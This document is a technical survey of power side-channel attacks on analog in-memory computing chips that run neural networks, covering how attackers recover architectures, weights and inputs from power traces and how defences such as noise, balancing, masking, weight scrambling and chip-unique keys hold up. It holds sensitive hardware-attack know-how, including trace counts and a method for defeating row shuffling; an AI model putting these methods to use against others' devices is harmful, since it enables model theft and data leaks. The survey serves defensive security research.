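Some of what a power measurement reveals doesn't depend on the exact current. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, simulated a resistive-memory accelerator whose tiles each have 128 rows and 128 columns. They loaded an image classifier onto 23 tiles, then tried to work out its structure from each tile's simulated power trace, a recording of power use over time during one run. Each feature of the traces reveals something different about that structure.

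| Feature of the trace | What it indicates | Result for the 23 tiles |
|---|---|---|
| When a tile starts | Which tiles form one layer, and the order of the layers | Five layers |
| How many multiplications a tile does per image | The type of layer: convolutional layers repeat, fully connected layers run once | Two convolutional, three fully connected |
| How long the ADCs are busy | How many columns hold weights, hence how many outputs the layer has | 6, 16, 120, 84 and 10 outputs |
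| Average power of the array | How many rows hold weights, hence the size of the filter | 5 × 5 filter in the second layer |

The figure of 120 outputs comes from counting tiles and ADC conversions. In this design, four ADCs share a tile's 64 column results, so each ADC makes 16 conversions for a full tile. In the first fully connected layer, the ADCs on some tiles stopped after 12 conversions, so those tiles used 96 of their 128 columns. Three full tiles and one partial tile side by side use 480 columns. Each weight takes four cells (a positive and a negative side, each split into two 4-bit digits), so 480 columns make 120 outputs.

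Average power gives only a rough count of rows, but the attacker doesn't need a precise one. A filter occupies as many rows as its width times its height times the number of incoming channels. The second convolutional layer has six incoming channels and fills two tiles, so it must use between 129 and 256 rows. A 3 × 3 filter would need 54 rows, a 5 × 5 filter 150 and a 7 × 7 filter 294. Since designers nearly always choose odd sizes, the number of tiles alone would have been enough to identify the filter as 5 × 5. Larger networks leave more possibilities, so the power measurement would matter more there.

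The recovered structure matched the original, a small classifier called LeNet. The attack recovers none of LeNet's roughly 62,000 weights, and LeNet's design has been public for decades. Most networks run on small devices also have public designs, but a company with an unusual architecture would lose more. Knowing the structure is mainly useful as a first step towards stealing the weights.

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker knows the size of the arrays and the type and number of ADCs, which a determined person could learn by dissecting a second chip. The attacker also controls the inputs and can wait for the chip to finish one image before sending the next, so that layers don't work on different images at the same time. The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can measure every tile separately. A measurement at the chip's supply pin would give only the sum of all 23 tiles'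 power traces. The researchers suggest holding an electromagnetic probe over one tile at a time, since such probes can resolve details smaller than a millimetre and a comparable prototype tile measures half a millimetre on each side. Otherwise the attacker would have to remove the chip's protective layer and touch the power lines beneath it.

In noise tests at 10 billion samples a second, the method found the correct column count with noise of up to 2 milliwatts. At 1 billion samples a second it tolerated up to 1 milliwatt, and at 500 million it worked only without noise. Fully connected layers failed first because they run once per image, so the attacker has only one chance to find the right moment in the trace. Good oscilloscopes far exceed these sampling rates, and an attacker with the device in hand can repeat the same image and average the results.

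These results all come from simulation, and the survey by Sorrentino and colleagues notes that nobody has validated the attack on a fabricated resistive-memory chip. The evidence from digital hardware is better. The survey describes a remote attack called MERCURY, which used measured voltage fluctuations to recover the structure of networks running on an Nvidia accelerator design, with an error rate below 1%. The accelerator ran on a programmable chip. An analog chip spreads its layers over separate tiles that start one after another, so its timing should be at least as easy to interpret.

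### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

To go from structure to weights, attackers usually use correlation power analysis, a technique from the study of encryption hardware. The attacker guesses a secret value, calculates how power use should vary across known inputs if the guess were right, and compares this prediction with the measured traces. The correlation coefficient ρ measures how well they agree, with 1 or −1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The attacker repeats this for every candidate value and keeps the one that fits best.

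Sapui simulated this attack on analog arrays of resistive and magnetic memory. The model includes variation between cells, the resistance and capacitance of the wires, the circuits that deliver power to the chip, and measurement noise. To estimate how many traces an attacker needs, Sapui uses the rule of thumb

$$N \approx z^2/\rho^2,$$

where $z$ sets how confident the attacker wants to be. With $z$ = 5 and a correlation of 0.24, this gives about 430 traces. Sapui's estimates for one layer, measured while the columns add up their currents, range from 343 to 567 traces for resistive memory and from 473 to 772 for magnetic memory, which has a smaller gap between its states and therefore a weaker signal.

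The lowest figures in each range are for the chips with the most smoothing capacitance on the power supply. In the simulation, smoothing made the attack easier because it removed mainly the fast switching noise of the surrounding circuits and left the slower array current in place. Adding capacitors to steady the supply may therefore help an attacker.

In a simulated three-layer network, the estimated number of traces needed rose from 517 for the first layer to 866 for the second and 1,737 for the third. Each layer ended in an analog circuit that compresses large values, so the deeper layers produced smaller variations. If the number kept growing at that rate, an eighth layer would need about 36,000 traces. That is a long extrapolation from three points, but a chip processing 30 images a second would produce that many traces in twenty minutes.

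These numbers probably understate the attacker's work. The rule of thumb gives the number of traces needed to tell a correlation from noise, not the number needed to tell the right guess from a nearly right one. Suppose the attacker isolates a single cell and tests the guesses 50 µS and 60 µS. The second guess predicts currents 1.2 times as large as the first for every input, and since correlation ignores scale, both fit the traces equally well. The attacker then has to compare absolute currents, which requires careful calibration, or use the slight curve in how the wires charge. Sapui's layer-by-layer figures are also estimates from this formula, not counts from completed extractions of a network.

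### Why a network is harder to extract than a key

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested how far correlation analysis can go when an attacker wants every weight of a trained network. They simulated digital hardware and at first gave the attacker perfect traces without any noise. Under those conditions a standard attack recovers the key of the AES cipher from fewer than ten traces. The networks needed far more, even though the attacker already knew their architecture. (All three classify small colour images.)

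| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 200,000 were not enough |

The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the network's depth, while the number of weights made little difference. Exact copies were harder to obtain, and even 150,000 noise-free traces left some weights of the smallest network wrong. Noise increased the number of traces needed. The smallest network took about 200,000 traces at a low noise level and 400,000 when the researchers doubled the noise. When they doubled it again, 800,000 were not enough. At a noise level matched to earlier physical measurements on GPUs, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces.

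Part of the difficulty comes from digital arithmetic and would disappear on an analog chip. Qaiss and colleagues studied networks that use 16-bit floating-point numbers, a format that keeps about three decimal digits. The hardware adds products to a running total one at a time, and when the total is around a thousand times larger than the next product, rounding discards the product. Neighbouring guesses then lead to identical predicted data, so an attacker can't tell them apart however many traces they collect. On an analog chip, a cell that contributes 2 µA raises the column current by that amount whether the rest of the column carries 10 µA or 10 mA.

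The ADC rounds only once per column, and an attacker can avoid that rounding by measuring the array's current. The search is also shorter, because an analog cell has 16 possible values, or at most 256, while the attacker in the digital simulation had to choose among about 35,000 for each weight.

Other difficulties for the attacker are worse on an analog chip. On a digital chip, the running total that causes the rounding problem also helps the attacker, because it changes with each product and so exposes the weights one after another. A crossbar adds all its products in a single step. The attacker can get around this in the first layer by switching on one row at a time, but can't do so directly in later layers, whose inputs come from the layer before.

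Even with a single row active, one cell contributes only a small part of the total current. A row of 128 cells averaging 50 µS and driven at 0.2 V draws 1.28 mA. If the cells have 16 levels between 1 and 100 µS, moving one cell up by one level adds 1.3 µA, about a thousandth of the total. If the noise in a single trace were ten times as large as this increase, the attacker would need about 2,500 repetitions to be reasonably sure of the change. Sapui considers analog arrays especially vulnerable to averaging because the weights stay in place while the attacker repeats the measurement. That seems overstated insofar as a digital accelerator also multiplies by the same weights each time.

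The network's own behaviour is the obstacle that carries over unchanged. A classifier reduces an image to a few categories, so the data vary less and less as they pass through the layers, and correlation analysis depends on variation. If row 2 of the four-cell array received a zero for every image, its cells of 20 and 80 µS would never draw current, and no power measurement could reveal their values. Qaiss and colleagues reduced this problem in the later layers of their networks by using realistic images instead of random ones and by choosing, for each weight, the part of the image that gave the most varied inputs. The attacker also has to recover the layers in order, because predicting the inputs to layer five requires a working copy of layers one to four. Analog tiles make the attack somewhat easier, since a probe held over one tile picks up only one layer, whereas a digital processor runs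 all its layers through the same circuits.

An attacker doesn't need a perfect copy, though. Weights that never receive a signal don't affect the output either, and small errors in the others often cancel in later layers. Qaiss and colleagues also tried keeping only the early layers that the attack had recovered well and retraining the rest. Retraining took less data when they kept more layers. For an analog chip, the most realistic form of the attack seems to be recovering the first layer or two, whose inputs the attacker controls, and training the rest on the chip's outputs.

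### Recovering what the chip is processing

Inputs are easier to recover than weights, and input recovery has been tested on a real chip. In *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) carried out what they describe as the first power attack on a fabricated analog array. Their prototype is a charge-domain design in a 28-nanometre process, with weights in SRAM and 256 rows of inputs. They put a 10-ohm resistor in each of its two supply lines and recorded the current while the array ran the first layer of an image classifier on a brain scan.

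The attack works because the chip processes its inputs one binary digit at a time. A step with more 1s among its inputs switches more capacitors and so draws more current. For example, a pixel with brightness 200 is 11001000 in binary, so if the pixels around it are similar, the supply current is high in three of the eight steps and low in the other five. The researchers used the highest current in each step to estimate the share of 1s, then multiplied each estimate by its bit's place value (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128) and added the results to get a brightness value for each position in the image. They needed to know the size of the array and the order in which it processes the bits, but not the weights.

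They scored the results by structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. The pictures rebuilt from the two supply lines scored 0.71 and 0.68, and the main structures of the brain were recognisable. Even perfect knowledge of the share of 1s in each step would have given only 0.92, because each step mixes the pixels in a 3 × 3 patch, which blurs the picture slightly. These figures come from one image, with the array running by itself. In a product, many arrays work at once and their currents overlap in the supply. EnCharge's EN100 also computes with capacitors, so the experiment is more relevant to it than to flash or resistive chips, but nobody appears to have tried the attack on that card.

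An attacker can also use a neural network to interpret power measurements. *PowerGAN* (2023) trained an image-to-image generator on simulated power data and used it to reconstruct brain scans without any knowledge of the model on the chip. The attack worked despite high measurement noise and conventional countermeasures that inject noise. However, because the generator has learned what brain scans look like, it may add convincing details that come from its training examples rather than from the patient.

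Input recovery matters when someone can measure the power of a device that is processing somebody else's data, such as a technician servicing a medical scanner or the supplier of a doctored power adapter. Often, though, the person holding the device already has access to its inputs. For example, someone who steals a drone can look at the camera feed.

In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) studied what an attacker can learn about a network's training data from its weights. They used no power measurements and assumed that the attacker already has the weights and knows the architecture. The attacker starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it until the network confidently assigns it to a chosen category, such as the digit 3. The result resembles a typical member of that category. The researchers scored each image by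 its similarity to the closest test image of the same category, so their results don't show whether a particular training record can be recovered. A typical image can still be sensitive. If a face recogniser treats each person as a category, for example, the image is an approximate portrait of that person.

Their simulations covered spiking networks, in which neurons exchange brief pulses, on resistive memory. Moving the network from software to simulated memristors hardly changed what the attacker could learn: the similarity score for one digit was 0.368 in software and 0.360 on the array. Hardware faults changed the score more, in both directions. A shift in the neurons' firing threshold raised the average score from 0.328 to 0.498 and lowered the network's accuracy from 95.9% to 70.2%. Noise in the weights lowered the score to 0.211 and the accuracy to 78.9%. Analog hardware's imperfections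 therefore don't reliably protect training data, and when they do help, they also reduce the network's accuracy.

### Hiding the signal in noise and time

The simplest countermeasure is to add noise. In Sapui's simulations, small random disturbances at the input of an 8-bit ADC raised the median number of traces for a successful attack from 430 to 690. After 1,000 traces, 81% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 97% without the noise. The extra traces delay the attacker by a few seconds or minutes. Doubling the noise forces the attacker to collect four times as many traces, because random noise averages out with the square root of their number. But more noise also disturbs the chip's own results, and a network that already has to cope with drift and programming errors can't tolerate much more.

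Disguising the timing is meant to stop attackers from working out the network's structure. Wang and colleagues suggest starting the tiles at random or identical times, running idle tiles as decoys, and feeding in dummy inputs so that the attacker can't count the real ones. To hide how many columns a tile uses, its ADCs could add fake conversions until they match the number in a full tile. The amount of extra work depends on how full the tiles are. In the layer with 120 outputs, 12 of the 16 tiles are full and the other four stop after 12 conversions per ADC, so the padding would add about 7% to the layer's conversions. A layer that uses a quarter of a tile would do four times as many conversions as it needs. The researchers mention these overheads but don't measure them.

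Sapui proposes adding small random delays to the comparators, the circuits that detect whether a voltage is above or below a reference. The delays change with each run, so the same event appears at a slightly different time in each trace, and averaging the traces blurs it. However, the delays don't change the size of the current, and an attacker who can find a recognisable feature in each trace can try to realign the traces.

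### Making every input draw the same current

Balancing is meant to remove the signal rather than hide it. In the four-cell example, the rows have sums of 60 and 100 µS. Adding a third column with a 40 µS cell in row 1 and an empty position in row 2 brings both sums to 100 µS, so an attacker measuring the total current can no longer tell the rows apart. The third column's output is unused, but at the example's inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V the column adds 8 µA to the original 22 µA, so the array draws 36% more current.

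This kind of balance requires cells that are programmed accurately and keep their values. If the dummy cell ends up at 42 µS instead of 40 µS, the rows differ by 2 µS, and an attacker can detect the difference by averaging many measurements. Phase-change cells also drift, and cells at different levels may drift at different rates, so rows that match after programming can gradually diverge.

Balancing the weights does not hide the inputs either, and may even expose them. Once both rows sum to 100 µS, the total current is 100 µS times the sum of the input voltages, so an attacker can work out that sum without knowing the individual weights. To hide the inputs as well, the designer would have to pair each row with a complementary one whose voltage brings the pair's total to a fixed value. This at least doubles the number of rows and sets the current at its maximum for every input, which is a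 serious drawback on a chip meant to save energy.

Several researchers have simulated versions of this idea. Wang and colleagues propose dummy conductances in unused columns, which works only if the layer leaves some columns free. Sapui applied full balancing to a resistive-memory circuit that performs the XOR operation for AES encryption. This adds a complementary copy of every bit, doubling the array from 8 to 16 columns. The simulated attack recovered the key from the unprotected circuit after about 211 traces, but failed on the balanced one even after a million. Full balancing suits an encryption circuit better than a neural network because the encryption circuit stores only 0s and 1s and reads only two rows at a time.

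For the neural-network array, Sapui balanced only the comparators, by adding a duplicate that draws complementary current. In simulation, the comparators' power use became almost flat, and correlation attacks on the protected array failed. The comparison slightly favours the defence, because the unprotected array had 16 active rows and the protected one had 8. The array's own current also remains unbalanced.

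Sayyah Ensan and colleagues report some of the few overhead figures for analog or resistive designs, though the figures are for their logic circuits, not neural networks. Redundant inputs that disguise the size of each gate added 25% to area and 20% to power, but an attacker can still find the function with more work. Rewriting each function in a longer form increased power by 36% and about tripled the attacker's effort.

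### Masking, and why it suits digital circuits

The best-founded defence in digital hardware is masking, which splits each secret bit into two shares so that the circuit never handles the bit directly. The shares give the secret when combined with XOR, an operation that outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. The bit 1 becomes either (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the bit 0 becomes either (0, 0) or (1, 1), chosen at random each time. Each share by itself is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so an attacker who measures the power used to process one share learns nothing about the secret, however many measurements they take. The attacker can combine measurements of both shares, but this magnifies the noise.

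The cost arises in multiplication. For single bits, multiplying means applying the AND operation, and the product of two split bits is

$$(a_1 \oplus a_2)(b_1 \oplus b_2) = a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1 \oplus a_2b_2,$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. One AND becomes four, and the circuit usually also needs fresh random bits to add the four results together safely. If only one of the two factors is secret, two products are enough.

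Masking has been built into a chip for digital in-memory computing, which keeps weights in SRAM and adds the products with logic gates instead of currents. In *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* (2024), Ashok, Maji and colleagues at MIT and IBM reported measurements of a macro (a compute array with its supporting circuits) that calculates on Boolean shares. The macro also protects the model on the bus that loads it from outside and generates its secret key on the chip. It is a research prototype, but it is stronger evidence than any of the simulated defences, because masking often fails in practice through circuit details that simulations leave out.

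Digital arrays need such protection as much as analog ones. *Extracting Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Through Power Analysis of Adder-Trees* describes an attack on the gates that add up the products. It sorts the power traces into clusters according to how many 1s the stored weights contain. The weights 0011 and 0101 both have two 1s and fall into the same cluster, so the attack then compares unknown weights with known ones to separate them. Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks*, also attacked an unprotected SRAM design successfully, and developed two defences. The one they call Balanced Obfuscated-path takes less area and runs faster. Their Glitch Aware design resists advanced attacks better. (A glitch is a brief unwanted switching that occurs when signals reach a gate at slightly different times. Glitches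 can undo masking, because for a moment the gate's power use may depend on both shares.)

Sapui found a way to mask in resistive memory too, but it works only for encryption because it relies on XOR, while a neural network relies on addition. The chip stores 16 versions of AES's lookup table, each scrambled with a different random mask and stored with a matching key, and picks one at random for every operation. The scheme needs no new circuits, only 16 times the memory for the table, and it withstood a million simulated traces.

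That difference is the main reason masking doesn't carry over to summed currents. Currents on a shared wire add, so the shares of a conductance would have to add up to the secret value. Suppose the designer splits the 50 µS cell at random into two cells of 30 and 20 µS, or 12 and 38 µS. At 0.2 V the two cells draw 6 and 4 µA, or 2.4 and 7.6 µA. Either way the supply delivers 10 µA, as it did for the original cell. Masking hides the secret in a digital circuit because the power used by the two shares, unlike in a crossbar, doesn't add up to the power used by the secret bit. Splitting an input voltage into two random parts and applying them one after the other fails in the same way, since the attacker only has to add the two measurements.

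A designer could try to break this link by letting values wrap around, like hours on a clock. With 16 levels, the weight 5 could become the shares 13 and 8, which add up to 21, or 16 more than 5. Over many random choices the average total is then 15, whatever the weight. But the digital logic has to remove the surplus 16s from each column's result, and that works only if the result is exact. Analog columns routinely have one-level errors, and near the wrap-around point such an error turns a 0 into a 15. The ADC would also need a wider range to avoid clipping the larger sums.

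The masks must also change, because if the shares 13 and 8 stay in the array for months, the attacker can measure them by averaging, like any other weights. Each change means rewriting the cells. SRAM can be rewritten constantly, but flash cells would reach their rated write limit in about ten weeks if the chip changed its masks once a minute, and each change would take another round of slow write-verify programming.

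## Storing weights in scrambled or chip-specific form

Weight hiding scrambles the weights only once, so it avoids the constant rewriting that masking requires. The designer writes the scrambled values into the array, and the chip adjusts its inputs or outputs during each calculation to get correct results. A thief who reads the cells gets numbers that give wrong answers without the same adjustment.

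The adjustment has to take little computation. Adding a separate secret number to every weight is impractical because correcting for it takes as much arithmetic as the network itself. Designers instead use changes that a few switches or one subtraction per result can undo. The table shows three of them on the four-cell array, with inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V.

| Change | Row 1 (µS) | Row 2 (µS) | Column currents (µA) | What restores 12 and 10 µA |
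|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 10 | 20, 80 | 12, 10 | Nothing needed |
| Swap the rows | 20, 80 | 50, 10 | 9, 17 | Swap the inputs |
| Swap the columns | 10, 50 | 80, 20 | 10, 12 | Swap the results |
| Replace each value *g* with 100 − *g* | 50, 90 | 80, 20 | 18, 20 | Subtract each result from 30 µA |

Without the key, the swapped rows produce 9 and 17 µA, and the example's 4-bit ADC would clip the 17 to 15. With the key, the chip sends 0.1 V to row 1 and 0.2 V to row 2, and the columns carry 12 and 10 µA again. The correction in the last line of the table is 100 µS times the sum of the inputs. It is the same for every column, so the chip calculates it once. However, that line's currents of 18 and 20 µA need an ADC with a wider range and therefore coarser steps.

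### Reordering rows or columns

If a designer swaps two columns in one layer and also swaps the two rows of the next layer that receive their outputs, the network works exactly as before, without any key. A keyed reordering therefore hides only which row of the next layer each output should go to.

Huang and colleagues' defence, DualSecure, has two halves. The first, tuning to one chip's ADC offsets, reduced the accuracy of clones. The second reorders a layer's rows before programming and places a small SRAM array in front of the weights to route each signal to its new row. Each column of the routing array contains a single 1, whose position selects the input to pass on. The pattern of 1s is the key, which the owner keeps on a server and sends to the device after the user logs in. The SRAM loses the key when the power goes off.

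In one simulation, reordering the rows of just one layer reduced an eight-layer image classifier's accuracy from about 92% to below 20% when the attacker used a random key. The first layer is a poor choice because images have three colour channels, which leaves an attacker only six possible row orders to try. Deeper layers have more channels but need larger routing arrays.

For a weight array of 128 rows and 128 columns, the routing array and its circuits take up about 23% more area than the weight array with its ADCs. They use about 23% as much energy as the weight array and ADCs, but add only 1.4 nanoseconds to a 146-nanosecond operation. Adding routing hardware to every layer would increase the area of a chip with 2-bit weights by about half. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend protecting only the two most significant bits of each weight in one early layer.

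Much of that area is wasted, because the routing array stores 16,384 bits when about 716 are enough to specify an order for 128 rows. A Benes network does the same job with layers of small switches, each of which either passes two signals straight through or crosses them. For 128 signals it needs 13 layers of 64 switches, and so 832 key bits. RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard, a two-level security framework* describes a design that uses Benes networks to shuffle individual bits of the stored data instead of whole rows, and encrypts off-chip data with AES.

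Restricting the possible row orders further reduces the hardware needed for scrambling. In *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) propose a circuit called the Keyed Permutor, which reorders rows within groups of three. They report about 2^109 possible keys, which matches 42 groups with six possible orders each. The circuit adds 2.34% to the transistor count of a 128 × 128 array.

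Rahman and Burleson simulated the circuits in three manufacturing processes. A protected array of 256 rows and 128 columns in the 45-nanometre process drew 9.8% more power, ran 5.5% slower and delivered 8.8% less current in its columns. With that reduction, column 1 of the four-cell example would deliver about 10.9 µA instead of 12, so the ADC would need recalibrating to maintain accuracy. It is unknown how much accuracy a network would lose, because they filled the array with preset values, not trained weights, to study the circuit's overhead.

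### Marking the weights

Rahman and Burleson's other mechanism, watermark columns, lets an owner recognise a stolen copy but doesn't hide the weights. Suppose the owner adds a column with cells of 30 and 70 µS to the four-cell array. The inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 V then produce 13 µA in that column, and the owner, who knows the secret values, can test a suspect chip for this current. The researchers add two such columns to each array, vary their position and give them dummy activity so that they look like the others.

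This kind of watermark catches a thief who copies whole arrays without examining them. The extra columns hold no part of the network, so a thief who finds them can omit them without losing accuracy. A thief who moves the weights into software, or trains an imitation on the chip's outputs, does not copy the extra columns at all. To check for the watermark, the owner also needs the suspect chip's raw column currents, which are as hard for the owner to reach as for a thief.

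### Flipping signs and bits

Where a pair of cells stores each weight, the designer can use a key to choose which pairs to swap, which reverses the sign of those weights. The four-cell array, read as one pair of columns, holds the weights 40 and −60 and outputs 2 µA. If the key says to flip row 2, the designer stores 20 and 80 µS there in the opposite order, so the weight becomes +60 and the output 14 µA. The chip corrects this by reversing the sign of that row's input, which takes only one key bit and a simple gate per row. The designer can also flip a whole column, and the chip then reverses the result after reading it.

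*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) shows how to do this for binarized networks, in which every weight and every signal between layers is +1 or −1. Each column adds up its products and compares the sum with a threshold, so a single comparator can replace the ADC. To flip a column, the designer reverses the sign of its weights, replaces the threshold $B$ with $2 - B$, and has the chip reverse the output.

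The 2 handles ties. Suppose a column's threshold is 0 and its products add up to 0. The original column outputs +1 because the sum reaches the threshold. Reversing the weights leaves the sum at 0. Without the 2, the threshold would also stay at 0, so the column would again output +1, and the final reversal would wrongly turn this into −1. With a threshold of 2, the column outputs −1, which the final reversal turns into the correct +1. The shift changes no other case because the sum and the threshold are always even. The protected network therefore gives the same answers as the original, provided the comparators are accurate.

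Rajendran and colleagues also combined sign flips with swaps, in which each key bit determines whether two rows or columns are swapped. Their network classifies handwritten digits with 96.74% accuracy, but running it on the scrambled weights without the key reduced accuracy to between 7.66% and 13.3%, about what guessing would give. Scrambling one layer reduced accuracy as much as scrambling all three. According to the group's earlier work, the extra gates add less than 1% to the power.

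A designer can also flip only the bits that matter most. *SNNGX* (2024) chooses which weights to encrypt with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly mutates and selects candidate solutions. In one layer of a network that recognises hand gestures, encrypting 17 of 1,152 weights reduced accuracy to 9.1%. The paper recommends encrypting at least 30 weights in any layer, because a brute-force search becomes practical below that. Even with 30 encrypted, more than 95% of this layer's weights remain unencrypted. A thief with some suitable training examples could try to relearn the encrypted ones, which is much easier than training the whole network.

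### Keys made from manufacturing differences

A key stored in non-volatile memory on the same chip would need as much protection as the weights. According to *PUFiM*, a 2025 proposal for ferroelectric memory, earlier lightweight encryption schemes left the origin of the keys unclear and unprotected. DualSecure fetches its key from a server, which doesn't suit a device that must start offline.

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that derives a secret from random manufacturing differences. *Halide perovskite memristors as flexible and reconfigurable physical unclonable functions* describes a version that suits a crossbar. The circuit switches on a chosen set of rows, adds up the current in each of two neighbouring columns, and outputs 1 if the first column's total is larger and 0 otherwise.

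Suppose a designer adds two columns to the four-cell array and programs all four new cells to 50 µS. Their conductances come out at 51 and 49 µS in one column and 48 and 50 µS in the other. At 0.1 V on both rows, the columns carry 10.0 and 9.8 µA, so the chip's bit is 1. On a second chip, the same procedure might give 9.7 and 10.1 µA, and a bit of 0. Many such comparisons make a key. The chip derives the key at start-up, so it doesn't need to store it, and the factory can't deliberately reproduce it on another chip.

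The bits have to come out the same every time, because one wrong bit can put a row in the wrong place. Read noise can occasionally reverse a gap of 0.2 µA, so a good design uses pairs with larger gaps or adds error correction. Rajendran and colleagues note that a PUF may also yield fewer bits than the scheme needs, and suggest stretching them with a key derivation function. This makes the key longer but no harder to guess.

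The best-tested PUF for this purpose is part of RePACK, a scheme designed to protect the inputs and the network's structure as well as the weights. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2025) implemented it on a 40-nanometre resistive-memory chip in *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning*. Peking University, where the work was done, reports no errors in 144,000 bits after 100 million read cycles, and stable behaviour under changes of supply voltage and temperature and after long baking. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be several in a million, in which case a 128-bit key could contain a wrong bit about once in a thousand start-ups. The result therefore supports regular use without error correction but isn't quite conclusive.

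RePACK arranges the stored data according to the PUF's output, which the researchers call bipartite-sort coding, and this adds no clock cycles to a calculation. Its best-known figure is an "enumeration complexity" of 5.77 × 10^75 for a core with 128 columns, the number of arrangements an attacker would face when trying them one at a time. This equals the number of 256-bit patterns with equally many 0s and 1s (256 choose 128), so it probably counts the possible PUF patterns. It is not a measured attack time or a number of attacks withstood.

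Another Peking University group, Chen, Han and colleagues, calculates a different figure for the same scheme in *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI*. In a table comparing protected chips, they count the ways to choose 64 items from 128, which gives 2.4 × 10^37. The two figures for the same chip differ by a factor of more than 10^38 because the groups made different assumptions about what the attacker has to guess.

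A PUF ties the model to a chip, so unless the device also checks who is using it, the PUF produces the right key for a thief as well as for the owner. The thief can't move the scrambled weights to another chip, but can run the model on this one and record its inputs and outputs to train an imitation. Rajendran and colleagues also assume that the attacker can read every cell but can never observe the PUF or its output. That is a strong assumption, since the key bits have to travel from the PUF to the gates that use them, and an attacker with fine probes or good power measurements might intercept them.

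### Weights that work on only one chip

Chen and colleagues remove part of that weak point by keeping some of the secret in the array itself. In most resistive arrays, a transistor sits in series with each memory cell, and the two together determine the current. Suppose the pair should behave like a cell of 50 µS. If the transistor conducts 200 µS, the memory cell has to be at about 67 µS, because conductances in series combine as

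$$\frac{1}{g} = \frac{1}{g_{transistor}} + \frac{1}{g_{cell}}.$$

If a key lowers the transistor's gate voltage so that it conducts only 100 µS, the memory cell has to be at 100 µS to represent the same weight. A thief who reads 100 µS from the cell, without knowing the gate voltage, can't tell what it stands for. (These values are illustrative.)

The chip uses this effect together with a separate key that flips signs, and the two digital keys have 1,088 bits in total. The third secret is the transistors, which vary from chip to chip. The write-verify loop compensates for the transistors on the original chip, but a copy of the cell values wouldn't be adjusted for the transistors on another chip. If a thief copied the 67 µS cell to a chip whose transistor conducted 150 µS instead of 200, the cell and transistor together would conduct 46 µS instead of 50.

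The group manufactured the chip in a 28-nanometre process with 576 kilobits of resistive memory and tested it on heartbeat recordings. The network has about 23,000 weights and sorts heartbeats into five categories. The researchers put its energy use at 14.6 nanojoules per classification. *Physically unclonable memristor-based compute-in-memory chip for secure AI* reports in its abstract a power saving of more than a thousandfold over conventional digital hardware. It also reports that a clone's accuracy is below 40%, even when the thief has both digital keys and every stored value. This is the strongest hardware evidence for any scheme in this family, although the network is tiny and the clone test covers only a thief who doesn't retrain the network.

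Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, built one whole layer of a neural network from manufacturing differences. They used commercial SK hynix flash chips with more than 100 stacked layers of cells. A normal erase pulse uses 6 V. At 3 V, some cells lose their charge and others keep it, depending on small differences in how the factory doped each vertical string of cells. The resulting pattern is random but repeatable. The network uses it as a layer of fixed weights, and training adjusts the other layers around it.

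When the device is idle, the chip can also hide the fixed layer by programming all its cells to the same state, then restore it with another weak pulse lasting a few milliseconds. Accuracy stayed stable for up to 10,000 rounds of hiding and restoring when each weight used a single cell instead of a pair. A device would reach that number in about 14 months if it hid the layer once an hour, or in a week if it did so every minute.

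The position of the random layer matters a great deal. Park and colleagues compared different positions in a simulated network with four hidden layers, using measurements from the flash cells.

| Type and position of the chip-specific layer | Accuracy on the original chip | Accuracy after copying to another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, first layer | Poor | Falls sharply |
| Random weights, second layer | High | Falls sharply |
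| Random weights, third layer | High | Falls much less |
| Yes-or-no PUF outputs, second to fourth layer | Close to normal | Hardly changes |

In the last two cases, the ordinary layers before the random one had already done most of the classification, so a clone could work adequately with the wrong random layer. In any chip-specific scheme, a unique component protects the model only if the network depends on it.

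A network for heartbeat recordings with random weights in its second layer reached about 80% accuracy, which fell to about 20% when the network was copied to a different chip. Park and colleagues measured the cells on real chips but simulated the networks. Their training method adjusts each layer separately, which suits the wiring of commercial flash, but it performs poorly on harder tasks. They cite about 60% accuracy on a standard set of small colour images, compared with 80–90% for conventional training.

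Each chip has a different random layer, so each needs its own training run, which raises the cost of production. A thief who copied the other layers to a new chip and had suitable training data could train them to work with that chip's random layer, as the owner does. None of these experiments measured how much data that would take.

### Why a huge number of keys can still be weak

A key that determines the order of 128 rows has 128 × 127 × … × 1 possible values, or about 2^716. The encryption standard AES has as few as 2^128 keys. Judged by the number of keys alone, shuffling rows looks far safer than any encryption in common use.

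A large number of possible keys protects a secret only if an attacker has no better method than trying them one by one. This requires a nearly correct key to look as useless as a completely wrong one. Cryptograms, puzzles in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, don't meet this requirement. They have about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, but people solve them with a pencil because they can work out one letter at a time and check whether the result makes sense.

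Row shuffling doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a thief has read the swapped four-cell array and also has a working chip with its key loaded. The thief drives only the first input, at 0.2 V, and measures 10 and 2 µA in the columns. These currents match the row that holds 50 and 10 µS, so the first input connects to that row. For 128 rows, at most 127 such measurements reveal the whole order. The same method shrinks the search through the Keyed Permutor's 2^109 keys. If the thief knew which rows formed each group, there would be only 252 possibilities to check, six orders for each of 42 groups.

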